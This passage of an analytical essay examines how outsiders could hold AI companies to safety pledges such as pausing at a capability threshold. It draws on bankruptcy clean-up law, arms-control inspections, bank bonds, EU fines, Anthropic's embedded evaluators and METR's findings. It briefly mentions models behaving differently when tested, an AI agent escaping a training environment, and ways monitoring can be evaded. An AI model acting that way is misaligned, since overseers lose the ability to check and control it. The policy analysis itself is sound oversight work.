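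In *Midlantic* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a bankruptcy trustee may not abandon property in breach of a law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. It called this exception narrow and limited it to "imminent and identifiable harm". It did not decide whether New York would get its money back. The dissenting judges pointed out that the states wanted to protect their budgets as well as public health, and thought Congress had never meant to put the states' budgets ahead of other creditors.

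The Supreme Court of Canada went further in *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton Ltd* (2019). Redwater, an Alberta oil company with more than a hundred wells, pipelines and facilities, went bankrupt in 2015, when most of its wells were dry. Its trustee wanted to sell the productive sites for the creditors and disown the rest. Five of the seven judges refused to allow this. They held that cleaning up was a duty to the public, not a debt, so the money from Redwater's assets had to pay for it before any creditor received anything. The other two thought the clean-up orders were like any other creditor's claim.

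Suppose a failed company has assets worth 40, a clean-up that will cost 60, and other unsecured debts of 100. If the clean-up ranks as an ordinary debt, it gets 15. If it comes first, as in *Redwater*, it gets all 40, and the public still has to pay the other 20. A trust that already held 60 would pay for the whole clean-up, leaving the 40 for the other creditors.

Paying for the clean-up before repaying lenders also gives lenders a reason to check a company's wells before lending. But Cumming, a Canadian lawyer, warns that oil companies may find it harder to borrow, and that if the clean-up would use up all of a company's assets, there may be no point in starting insolvency proceedings.

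### Privacy promises in a bankruptcy sale

Some promises can't be secured by paying someone else to carry them out. Toysmart, an online toy shop, told customers it would never share their information with third parties. When it ran out of money in 2000, it tried to sell that information, including children's names and birthdates. The FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, sued to stop the sale.

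The FTC then voted three to two to accept a compromise that let Toysmart sell the list only with its whole website, and only to a buyer in a related business that agreed to follow the old privacy policy. Orson Swindle, who dissented, objected that "'never' really means never". State attorneys general also opposed any sale, and InternetNews' *Settlement Reached in Toysmart List Case* reports that the judge put off a ruling until a buyer appeared. No buyer did. According to *FTC vs. Toysmart* (Bronski, Chen and colleagues, 2001), a Disney subsidiary that owned 60% of Toysmart paid the creditors $50,000 in January 2001 to have the list destroyed.

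The genetic testing company 23andMe held the DNA data of about 13 million customers when it went bankrupt in March 2025. Its privacy statement, unlike Toysmart's, had warned that it might sell the data in a bankruptcy. The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with $256 million and promised to honour the privacy policies, but more than two dozen states sued to stop the deal. A non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki then won a second auction with $305 million (Ruwitch, 2025, *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe*). It promised to improve the policies and to let customers keep deleting their data.

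The judge called the sale of genetic data "a scary proposition" but noted that lawmakers had not banned it. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *23andMe Sale Decision Offers Lessons for Privacy Lawyers and State AGs*, he saw no need for customers to consent and rejected the privacy ombudsman's recommendations. When California asked him to delay the sale, he replied that customers "remain free to delete their accounts and data at any time", Insurance Journal (2025) reported. In October 2026 California reached a $6 million settlement with the bankrupt estate over an earlier data breach. The settlement still needed court approval when the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation* (2026) announced it.

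Customers fared fairly well in both cases, mostly because of who the buyer was. Disney had a family brand to protect, and doing so cost it only $50,000. A failed AI company's model weights might sell for billions, and few people could afford to buy them just to lock them away. *Midlantic* would probably not help, because it limits a trustee's power to abandon property, not to sell it. A buyer could promise to keep the old safety policy, but unless the court made that a condition of the sale, the buyer could then amend the policy as freely as the old owner could.

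The right to delete their data was the most useful protection 23andMe's customers had. It didn't depend on the company's money or the buyer's goodwill, and customers could use it before the sale. Members of the public who rely on an AI company's safety promises have no similar right.

### Which funds paid

| Arrangement | Who held the money | When the money arrived | What set the amount | Who could relax the duty |
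|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal self-bonds | The mining company | Only when the company replaced the bond | Estimated clean-up cost | State regulators, and Wyoming did |
| Federal well bonds | The government or a surety | Before drilling | Mostly fixed minimums from 1951 and 1960 | Federal officials, who left the minimums unchanged for decades |
| Nuclear trusts | Usually an outside trustee | During decades of operation | A minimum adjusted every year, or an estimate for the site | The NRC, though owners must report their balances |

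Nuclear trusts differ from self-bonds in every column, so comparing only those two can't show which difference matters. The Utah mine's operator had the same kind of duty as Alpha, but the state already held the money, so it could collect when the operator failed. The well bonds were also out of the operators' reach but were too small to pay for much. Outside custody seems necessary when a company fails, but it does little if nobody updates the amount.

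The power to waive a guarantee is harder to judge. Wyoming used it and lost nothing, because Alpha recovered. If coal prices had stayed low and Alpha had closed its mines, the same decision could have cost the state up to $350 million. A regulator is much less likely to waive a guarantee it already holds, since keeping the money does no new harm to the company.

### How far this carries over to AI

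Advance funding works for clean-up because a regulator can pay someone else to do the work. If a mining company disappears, the state can hire a contractor to restore the land years later. Some duties of AI companies are similar. A trust could pay another company to guard the weights of retired models or monitor a model that customers still use.

Once a company has broken a promise to pause by training a model, the money in a bond can't undo what the company learned or recover a stolen copy of the model. The bond can only deter the company beforehand, so the cost of a clean-up is not a useful basis for setting its size.

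An AI developer also has less time to fill a trust than the owner of a reactor, which can run for 40 years or more. If Anthropic set aside 1% of its revenue at October's annualized rate of $81 billion, it would have about $1.6 billion after two years, far less than the $25 billion bond estimated earlier for a three-month delay. To reach $25 billion in that time, it would need to set aside about 15%.

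Harm from an AI catastrophe could exceed any fund, and the people who set the fund's size might not account for catastrophe at all. Coal guarantees omit long-term water pollution because regulators approve only mines that they don't expect to cause it. Similarly, a company releases a model only after concluding that a catastrophe is very unlikely, so a fund based on that conclusion would contain little for one. Nuclear trusts pay to dismantle reactors but don't cover accidents. A separate scheme insures against those and caps what the owners can owe.

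The examples from all these industries also concern companies that fail, whereas a promise to pause mostly applies when a company succeeds. A rich company can afford to lose a bond that a bankrupt one could never have paid. Officials might also be lenient with a rich company, much as Wyoming was with Alpha, because they would rather it kept operating.

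## Can outsiders establish in time that the trigger has been met?

A trustee who holds a company's bond can't decide whether to release it until someone establishes what the company has done. If the bond secures a promise to pause at a capability threshold, outsiders have to check whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the company has paused. If the promise has a competitor clause, they also have to check what the company's rivals are doing.

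The evidence outsiders need depends on what they are checking. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous skill, but a model that fails a test may still have the skill. To confirm that a company has paused training, an outsider has to rule out training in every data centre it uses, including rented ones. Checking rivals requires access to several companies, each of which wants to hide its methods from the others.

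### The evaluators Anthropic admitted

Outside testers used to see most models only in their final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the danger also depends on how a company monitors and uses its models internally, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it tests models for a living and has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face case supports the argument.

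Amodei's September offer went well beyond pre-release testing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, named METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, as the first team with employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

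METR sent six people to Anthropic, which gave them company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

METR is funded by donations and takes no fee from Anthropic, though it accepts free use of the company's models. Anthropic does pay Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet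 for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The complaint about independence looks weaker since November, when METR published an awkward finding the month Anthropic went public, but nothing has addressed the complaint that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority.

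OpenAI has promised to admit embedded evaluators too. By the end of September it had published principles for outside assessments, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites them. Publishing principles is much easier for a company than giving outsiders desks and logins. Apollo suggests that evaluators test specific safety claims and publish the results. For example, if a company claims to monitor every internal use of a model, evaluators could look for uses that the monitoring misses.

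### What METR found in November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning those that software can grade. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

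The main measure was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025, including models that Anthropic had not released.

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
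| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and it ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. It also said its estimate might be too high, because messier tasks may not have sped up as much and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress.

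*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) contrasts METR's result with Amodei's plea for the industry to slow down. But he made that plea on 12 September, when most of the year that METR measured had already passed. The result shows that Anthropic had sped up by then, but not whether it slowed down afterwards.

The finding matters more for Anthropic's threshold. The company's policy counts progress as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the earlier rate, and METR estimated that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Her view is a reasonable reading of the central estimate, but the confidence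 interval includes values well below a doubling.

Without inside access, outsiders would have had a misleading picture. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

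In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review 113 days after 15 July. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier speed, it would have made as much progress in those 113 days as it once made in more than seven months.

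### Evidence that becomes more secret as it becomes more important

Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about the November report. It had already used its right to redact the report, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted the report, and list important evidence it could not discuss.

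Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence is plausible. If the company has found a way to double its speed, rivals would like to know how, and publishing the method could worsen the race. But the evidence becomes more valuable to rivals as the company gets further past the threshold, so the case for withholding it becomes stronger just when the public most needs it. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then examine the evidence without publishing all of it.

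### Reviews of what the company reports

Anthropic's policy provides for two other kinds of outside check.

| Check | What it covers | When Anthropic must arrange it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluation | Training, internal use of models, and safety practices | The policy doesn't require it | Anthropic can end the access |
| External review of a Risk Report | Reasoning, evidence and redactions | When the report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks | The reviewer starts from Anthropic's account |
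| Procedural review | Whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures | About once a year | It doesn't judge whether the models are safe |

Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, so its automatic duty to bring in a reviewer depends on the judgement that the reviewer would most need to check. The trust's right to request a review at any time is a useful safeguard, and Anthropic has arranged several reviews that its policy did not require.

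If Anthropic starts using a model internally just after one Risk Report's cut-off date, about eight months could pass before a reviewer comments on it. The cut-off can be up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may not appear for another six months. Anthropic then has a week to send that report to reviewers, whom it asks to comment within 30 days. It must publish its own analysis sooner if it decides that the model poses much greater risks than earlier ones, but it doesn't have to get that analysis reviewed.

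Reviews can still find mistakes that a company has missed or would prefer to ignore. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automated research. Six months later, METR reported something close to this.

The terms of access have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. For the November assessment, Anthropic gave up the veto but redacted much more, though that assessment also covered far more sensitive data.

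None of these checks shows Anthropic what its rivals are doing. METR (2025) planned to assess companies one by one and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. METR has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic. An evaluator with inside access to all of them could confirm that a rival had met a standard without revealing how. In the earlier example of five careful competitors, if a shared evaluator raised the chance of strong evidence about each from 80% to 95%, the chance of strong evidence about all five would rise from 33% to 77%.

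### Inspectors at the missile factory

States have much more experience of checking each other. The first nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites and other remote surveillance, which each side promised not to obstruct. Satellites could count missile silos but couldn't look inside a factory. The INF Treaty of 1987 added inspectors, who worked in several stages:

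1. The two countries exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and sites.
2. Inspectors visited those sites to check the lists, and later watched the missiles being destroyed.
3. Each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and fewer later. Inspectors named the site only after they had landed, and the host then had nine hours to get them there.
4. Up to 30 inspectors lived beside one missile plant in each country and checked any vehicle leaving it that was large enough to carry a banned missile.

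The Soviet plant at Votkinsk still made a legal missile whose first stage resembled a banned missile's, so American inspectors had to measure and sometimes X-ray the cargo. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. But the right to inspect ended in 2001, and the United States later said that Russia had begun developing its banned cruise missile by the mid-2000s, when there were no inspectors to look for it.

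Missiles are easier to inspect than AI because they are large, come from a few plants, and can't be copied quickly. A data centre used to train a forbidden model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions.

### How states could check a limit on AI training

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

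Outside monitored sites, the draft also bans groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100s. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one. A secret site with 1,600 of them could reach the upper limit in 18 days. Inspectors could therefore tolerate missing a few small groups, but they would need to detect a hundred groups that a state had linked together.

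| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Chips that have disappeared, and new ones as they leave the factory | Chips that buyers hid before tracking began | Sales records and the cooperation of chipmakers |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared chips and connections at a known site | Secret sites, and software that disguises its purpose | Physical access and rules that protect secrets |
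| Power monitoring | Large secret sites | Small or scattered sites, and the difference between training and ordinary use | Electricity data, satellite images or both |
| Hardware records | Training that a developer did not declare | Chips without the recorder, or with one that someone has disabled | Tamper-resistant equipment |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Projects with a few loyal staff | Safe ways to report, and protection afterwards |

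Power use alone could miss a small site, so the methods need to work together. With cooling, an H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts. A site with 100,000 of them would need 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, which is hard to hide. The 1,600 chips in the secret site need only about 2.2 megawatts, as much as plenty of ordinary factories use.

Hardware records could reveal what a developer's chips were doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the model weights they hold. The developer would later give an inspector a record of its training, and the inspector would rerun small parts of the training to check that the results matched the fingerprints. A developer that had secretly trained another model would have fingerprints it couldn't explain. This works only if inspectors can find the chips and trust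 the mechanism that saves the fingerprints.

Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, then shift some of the work to tamper-resistant devices as those improve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, which rely variously on features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and people. It notes that many of the technologies have yet to be built or properly tested. If five methods each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 83%. The true figure would probably be lower, because a government that hides its chips well is likely to watch its staff closely too.

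A limit on computing power also becomes easier to evade as methods improve. If developers need a third as much computing power each year to reach the same ability, then in two years a run of 10²⁴ operations will achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore bans some research too. Research leaves far fewer physical traces than a data centre, so inspectors would depend more on interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that their system would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, but that progress in AI could undermine it. They acknowledged that the political will to adopt it did not exist.

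### When openness makes a state vulnerable

A country may refuse inspection even if the method is perfect. Agreements to limit weapons would save both sides money, yet they are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the openness needed to prove compliance may also show an enemy what to attack or how to gain an advantage. If proving compliance takes more openness than a state can safely allow, the two sides keep arming even though each would prefer a deal that both kept.

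A simple version of the argument uses the earlier test, in which d is the chance of detection, r the chance of punishment after detection, L the loss from punishment and g the gain from cheating. Let V be what the agreement is worth to a state, and suppose that openness does it harm of h × d. Cheating doesn't pay if d is at least g/(r × L), and the state will accept inspection only if d is at most V/h. An agreement is therefore possible only if

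g/(r × L) ≤ V/h

Suppose r is 1, L is 100, g is 40, V is 30 and h is 60. Detection has to be at least 40% likely, and the state will tolerate up to 50%, so an agreement is possible. If a breakthrough raises the gain from cheating, g, to 80, detection has to be at least 80% likely, and no level of openness satisfies both conditions. Meeting the trigger has then ruled out the inspections that would reveal it. But if better equipment halves the harm from openness, h, to 30, the state will tolerate up to 100%, and an agreement is possible again.

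States have reason to worry that inspectors will spy on them. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. At an AI data centre, an inspector might learn how a country trains its best models, or which power line to cut in a war. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal.

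Inspectors can sometimes check one fact without learning anything else. Under New START, they counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid the shape of each one. A monitoring device in a data centre might similarly report only whether a training run had exceeded the limit. The government hosting the data centre would fear a hidden transmitter, and the government relying on the device would fear a false reading, so both would have to examine it beforehand.

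### When the company or the state ends access

Governments often end inspectors' access when it becomes inconvenient, as North Korea and Russia did. In June 2022 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium, and Iran began removing 27 of the agency's cameras. The agency could no longer follow what Iran was doing at the sites the cameras had covered.

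No comparable case at an AI company is publicly known, but embedded evaluation is only a few months old. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but the law gives bank supervisors their access and the bank can't withdraw it. Even guaranteed access isn't always enough. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors when it failed in March 2023.

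A contract could make it harder for a company to remove its evaluators by guaranteeing them access for a fixed period and listing the systems, records and meetings they could see. The guarantee should last well beyond the date when the company expects to reach the threshold. Because an evaluator that hoped for more work might agree to leave quietly, a foundation or public body should hold the right as well and be able to ask a court to enforce it.

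Automatic publication could discourage a company from expelling evaluators to suppress bad news. Each month, evaluators could give a sealed summary to a third party, who would publish it unless the evaluators confirmed that they still had full access. The summary would have to omit anything that could help rivals or criminals, or the company would have good grounds to ask a court to block publication. It might say only that a model was close to a threshold and that the company had not met a stated safeguard. The company might respond by restricting what evaluators could learn, so the contract needs to list in detail the access they are entitled to.

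A stronger rule would treat refusing evaluators as a breach. Suppose a company would gain 50 by secretly continuing to train, the penalty for a breach is 100, and others punish 80% of the breaches they detect. With evaluators present, detection is 90% likely, so the expected penalty is 72 and the company pauses. If it can remove them freely, detection might fall to 20% and the expected penalty to 16. If removing them is itself a breach, detection is certain because everyone can see the removal, so the expected penalty is 80. The rule would still fail if the company stood to gain 200.

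The International Atomic Energy Agency already has a version of this rule. Under its standard agreements, its board can report a state to the Security Council if the agency is unable to verify that the state hasn't diverted nuclear material, even without proof that it has. But such a power can go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection that the accused state may not refuse, and no member has ever done so in nearly 30 years.

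Companies might also reduce access gradually, by answering questions late or holding important discussions elsewhere. Evaluators could publish a regular record of what they asked for, what they received and how long it took. Some interruptions would be legitimate, since a company that has just discovered an intruder may need to lock everyone out of its systems. The contract could allow a suspension of a few days if evaluators then received logs of everything the company ran while they were locked out.

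## Does it help to make the trigger earlier or automatic?

Evaluators can only report that a model has crossed a threshold, even if the company can't expel them. Someone then has to stop the work, just when the company has the most to lose by stopping. An earlier trigger would start the duty while the gain from a breach is still small and the enforcer is still strong. An automatic trigger would fix the consequence in advance, so that nobody has to choose it under pressure. OpenAI makes a similar case for early legislation, describing a "closing window" in which to establish safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it.

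### What an early trigger gains and wastes

Suppose a late trigger is right 90% of the time, meaning a pause is justified, but companies obey it only 10% of the time because so much is at stake by then. Suppose also that an early trigger is right 50% of the time and companies obey it 80% of the time. In the table, companies are assumed to obey false alarms as often as real ones.

| Out of 100 times the trigger is met | Late trigger | Early trigger |
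|---|---|---|
| A pause is justified, and the company pauses | 9 | 40 |
| A pause is justified, but the company continues | 81 | 10 |
| False alarm, and the company pauses needlessly | 1 | 40 |
| False alarm, and the company continues | 9 | 10 |

The early trigger produces 31 more justified pauses and 39 more needless ones. It is the better choice if a justified pause does at least 1.26 times as much good as a needless one does harm, which is a low threshold if the pause might prevent a catastrophe.

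False alarms from an early trigger could make companies less willing to obey it. If a justified pause does twice as much good as a needless one does harm, the early trigger remains the better choice only while companies obey it at least 34% of the time. An early pause can also come too soon to be useful, because researchers may not yet have the kind of model they need to study.

Anthropic has abandoned one early trigger. The first version of its policy required stronger safeguards for models that showed some ability to copy themselves and survive without human help. Thirteen months later, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that called only for more tests and faster preparation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and later decided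 that these abilities didn't need the stronger safeguards. In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its sixfold safety margin on the grounds that the science of testing was too immature to show how large the margin should be, though that uncertainty could equally have justified a larger one.

False alarms do less harm when the trigger requires less demanding measures. Suppose the early trigger required measures that did half as much good as a pause when justified and a quarter as much harm when needless. It would then be better than the late trigger whenever a justified pause did at least 0.82 times as much good as a needless pause did harm. Anthropic writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards for automated research, but it had not done so by July.

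### Bank bonds with a built-in trigger

Banks have used automatic triggers for more than a decade, in contingent convertible bonds. Such a bond is a loan to a bank that turns into shares, or that the bank no longer has to repay, once the bank's capital falls below a set percentage of its risk-weighted assets. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses first.

A bank with weighted assets of 1,000 and capital of 140 has a capital ratio of 14%. If it loses 75, the ratio falls to 6.5%, below a trigger of 7%. The bank then cancels bonds worth 40, which raises its capital to 105 and the ratio to 10.5%. Investors paid for the bonds years earlier, so nobody has to collect money from them in a crisis.

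Credit Suisse had issued bonds of this kind, but their capital trigger played no part in its collapse in March 2023. The bank's capital ratio was 14.1% at the end of 2022, while the trigger for such bonds is usually 5.125% or 7%. It was running out of cash because customers were withdrawing their deposits, which can destroy a bank even when its capital still looks healthy.

The bonds also had a second trigger, a "viability event", which depended partly on the authorities' judgement. On 19 March, while arranging for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, the Swiss government amended an emergency ordinance so that the financial regulator, FINMA, could order a write-off. That same day, FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to cancel all the bonds, worth about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. According to finews.asia's *What the AT1 Ruling Reveals About the Credit Suisse Rescue*, the bank had emailed FINMA that afternoon,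 urging it not to declare a viability event.

About 3,000 complainants challenged the order, and the Swiss Federal Administrative Court revoked it (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The court found that the viability event had not occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the state had provided only cash. It also found that no law gave FINMA the power to cancel the bonds, and that the amended ordinance was unconstitutional. It did not decide whether the investors would get their money back.

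The ruling may not stand. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) reported in October that the bond case was still pending, but that the Federal Supreme Court had overturned the same lower court in a related case about cancelled bonuses. The Supreme Court thought the lower court had read the government's powers too narrowly. Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026) reported that in March the Supreme Court had refused to let three bondholders see confidential exchanges between FINMA and UBS.

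The Swiss authorities were willing to act and imposed the loss in a single day, though they had a strong reason to, because it made the rescue easier. Other supervisors may now be more hesitant. Critics writing on the Oxford Law Blogs expect the ruling to add to bank supervisors' existing incentives to hold back.

An AI threshold could miss the actual danger, as the capital ratio did. A rule that stops work when a model passes a test of hacking skill would not be triggered by a model that deceives its developers. A regulator therefore needs some power to act when the automatic trigger fails, and the Credit Suisse case is a good reason to write that power into law beforehand.

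### The EU's deficit fines

European Union countries agreed in the 1990s to keep their budget deficits to 3% of GDP. Germany had wanted automatic penalties, but the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 left the main decisions to a vote of national finance ministers. By 2003 both France and Germany had exceeded the limit, and the European Commission recommended the last step before sanctions. France and Germany could each vote on the other's case. On 25 November too few ministers voted for the recommended step, and the ministers put both cases on hold. The EU's Court of Justice annulled that decision, but it could not make the ministers vote for the recommended step.

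In 2011, the EU reversed the voting rule for fining euro countries. If the Commission recommended a fine, it would take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejected it within ten days. The standard fine was 0.2% of GDP.

In July 2016 the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. The standard fines would have been about €2.2 billion and €360 million. The Commission recommended fines of zero, citing the difficult economy and the two governments' reforms, and the ministers agreed. The reversed vote had made it harder for ministers to block a fine, but the Commission still chose the amount, so the political pressure shifted to the Commission.

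Fining a government in fiscal trouble is hard because the fine adds to the trouble. If a country has a GDP of €1,000 billion and a deficit of €50 billion, its deficit is 5% of GDP. A fine of €2 billion raises that to 5.2%, further above the limit, unless the government cuts spending or raises taxes to pay for it. The ministers who decide on fines also know that their own country could be next. In the pact's first 25 years, they never fined a government for its deficit.

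In 2024 the EU cut the fine to at most 0.05% of GDP, payable every six months until the government acts. Cutting a fine to a quarter of its size makes it a stronger deterrent if ministers become more than four times as likely to impose it. Unlike these governments, a leading AI company could easily pay a fine, but a government that halts the company's best model may still damage its own economy. Smaller, repeated penalties might be easier to impose on AI companies too, but to deter delay they would still have to exceed what the company gains from each month of it.

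### How Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated research

A company can also escape a trigger by changing its definition. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and Anthropic changed its definition of such an acceleration twice in less than five months.

| Version | What counts as a dramatic acceleration |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
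| 3.1, April 2026 | Capabilities advance at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration |
| 3.4, July 2026 | They advance at twice both that rate and the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations without such help, and the trend "seems likely to lead" to greater acceleration |

Versions 3.1 and 3.4 also require that automation could plausibly explain much of the doubling.

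Anthropic made the April change because readers pointed out that the February wording could mean either doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. It chose the first, which is usually harder to reach because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) calls its changes "mostly clarificatory" in its changelog, but says that some changes to the threshold were substantive.

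The July change could matter a great deal. Suppose capabilities would rise by 10 points a year without AI's help, and rose by 14 a year during the best earlier period. A rate of 20 with AI's help would meet the April wording, but the July wording requires 28. Anthropic's aim of capturing only runaway acceleration is reasonable. But the change took effect on 8 July, and METR later thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had a week after the change had already passed the company's early warning threshold.

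Both revisions made this threshold harder to meet, but two revisions are too few to show a pattern. If honest corrections were equally likely to go either way, both would make the threshold harder to meet a quarter of the time. Between April and July, Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons became harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. A model now has to substitute for scarce world-leading experts, where before it only had to help a team significantly. But the weapon now only has to threaten damage comparable to that of COVID-19, rather than far beyond it.

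A trigger based on a number that nobody has to interpret would be harder to redefine. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on shared capability limits and suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but training a model to act on its own could make it much more dangerous without improving its score. Anthropic gave up fixed tests in 2024 partly because they might miss new risks.

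Incidents are easier to recognise than capabilities. Constantin also reports that an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment in September, and that OpenAI responded by temporarily halting work on its strongest models. OpenAI said this came "at a real competitive cost". An escape is harder to dispute than a forecast of runaway progress. But an escape is a late trigger, and a company might be able to hide it.

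### OpenAI, Microsoft and the panel on AGI

Companies can give outsiders a say in whether a trigger has occurred, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in a commercial contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a term under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies needed a more precise definition of AGI than the one in OpenAI's Charter, and a 2023 agreement reportedly defined it as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors.

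In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). By then Microsoft had secured rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. But OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft could lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods before 2030.

OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI too early, and the panel protected Microsoft against that. A safety threshold gives a company the opposite incentive, because declaring that it has been met brings only burdens. A panel that can only verify the company's own declaration could not act if the company stayed silent. A safety panel would need the power to open an investigation itself, and enough access to know when to do so.

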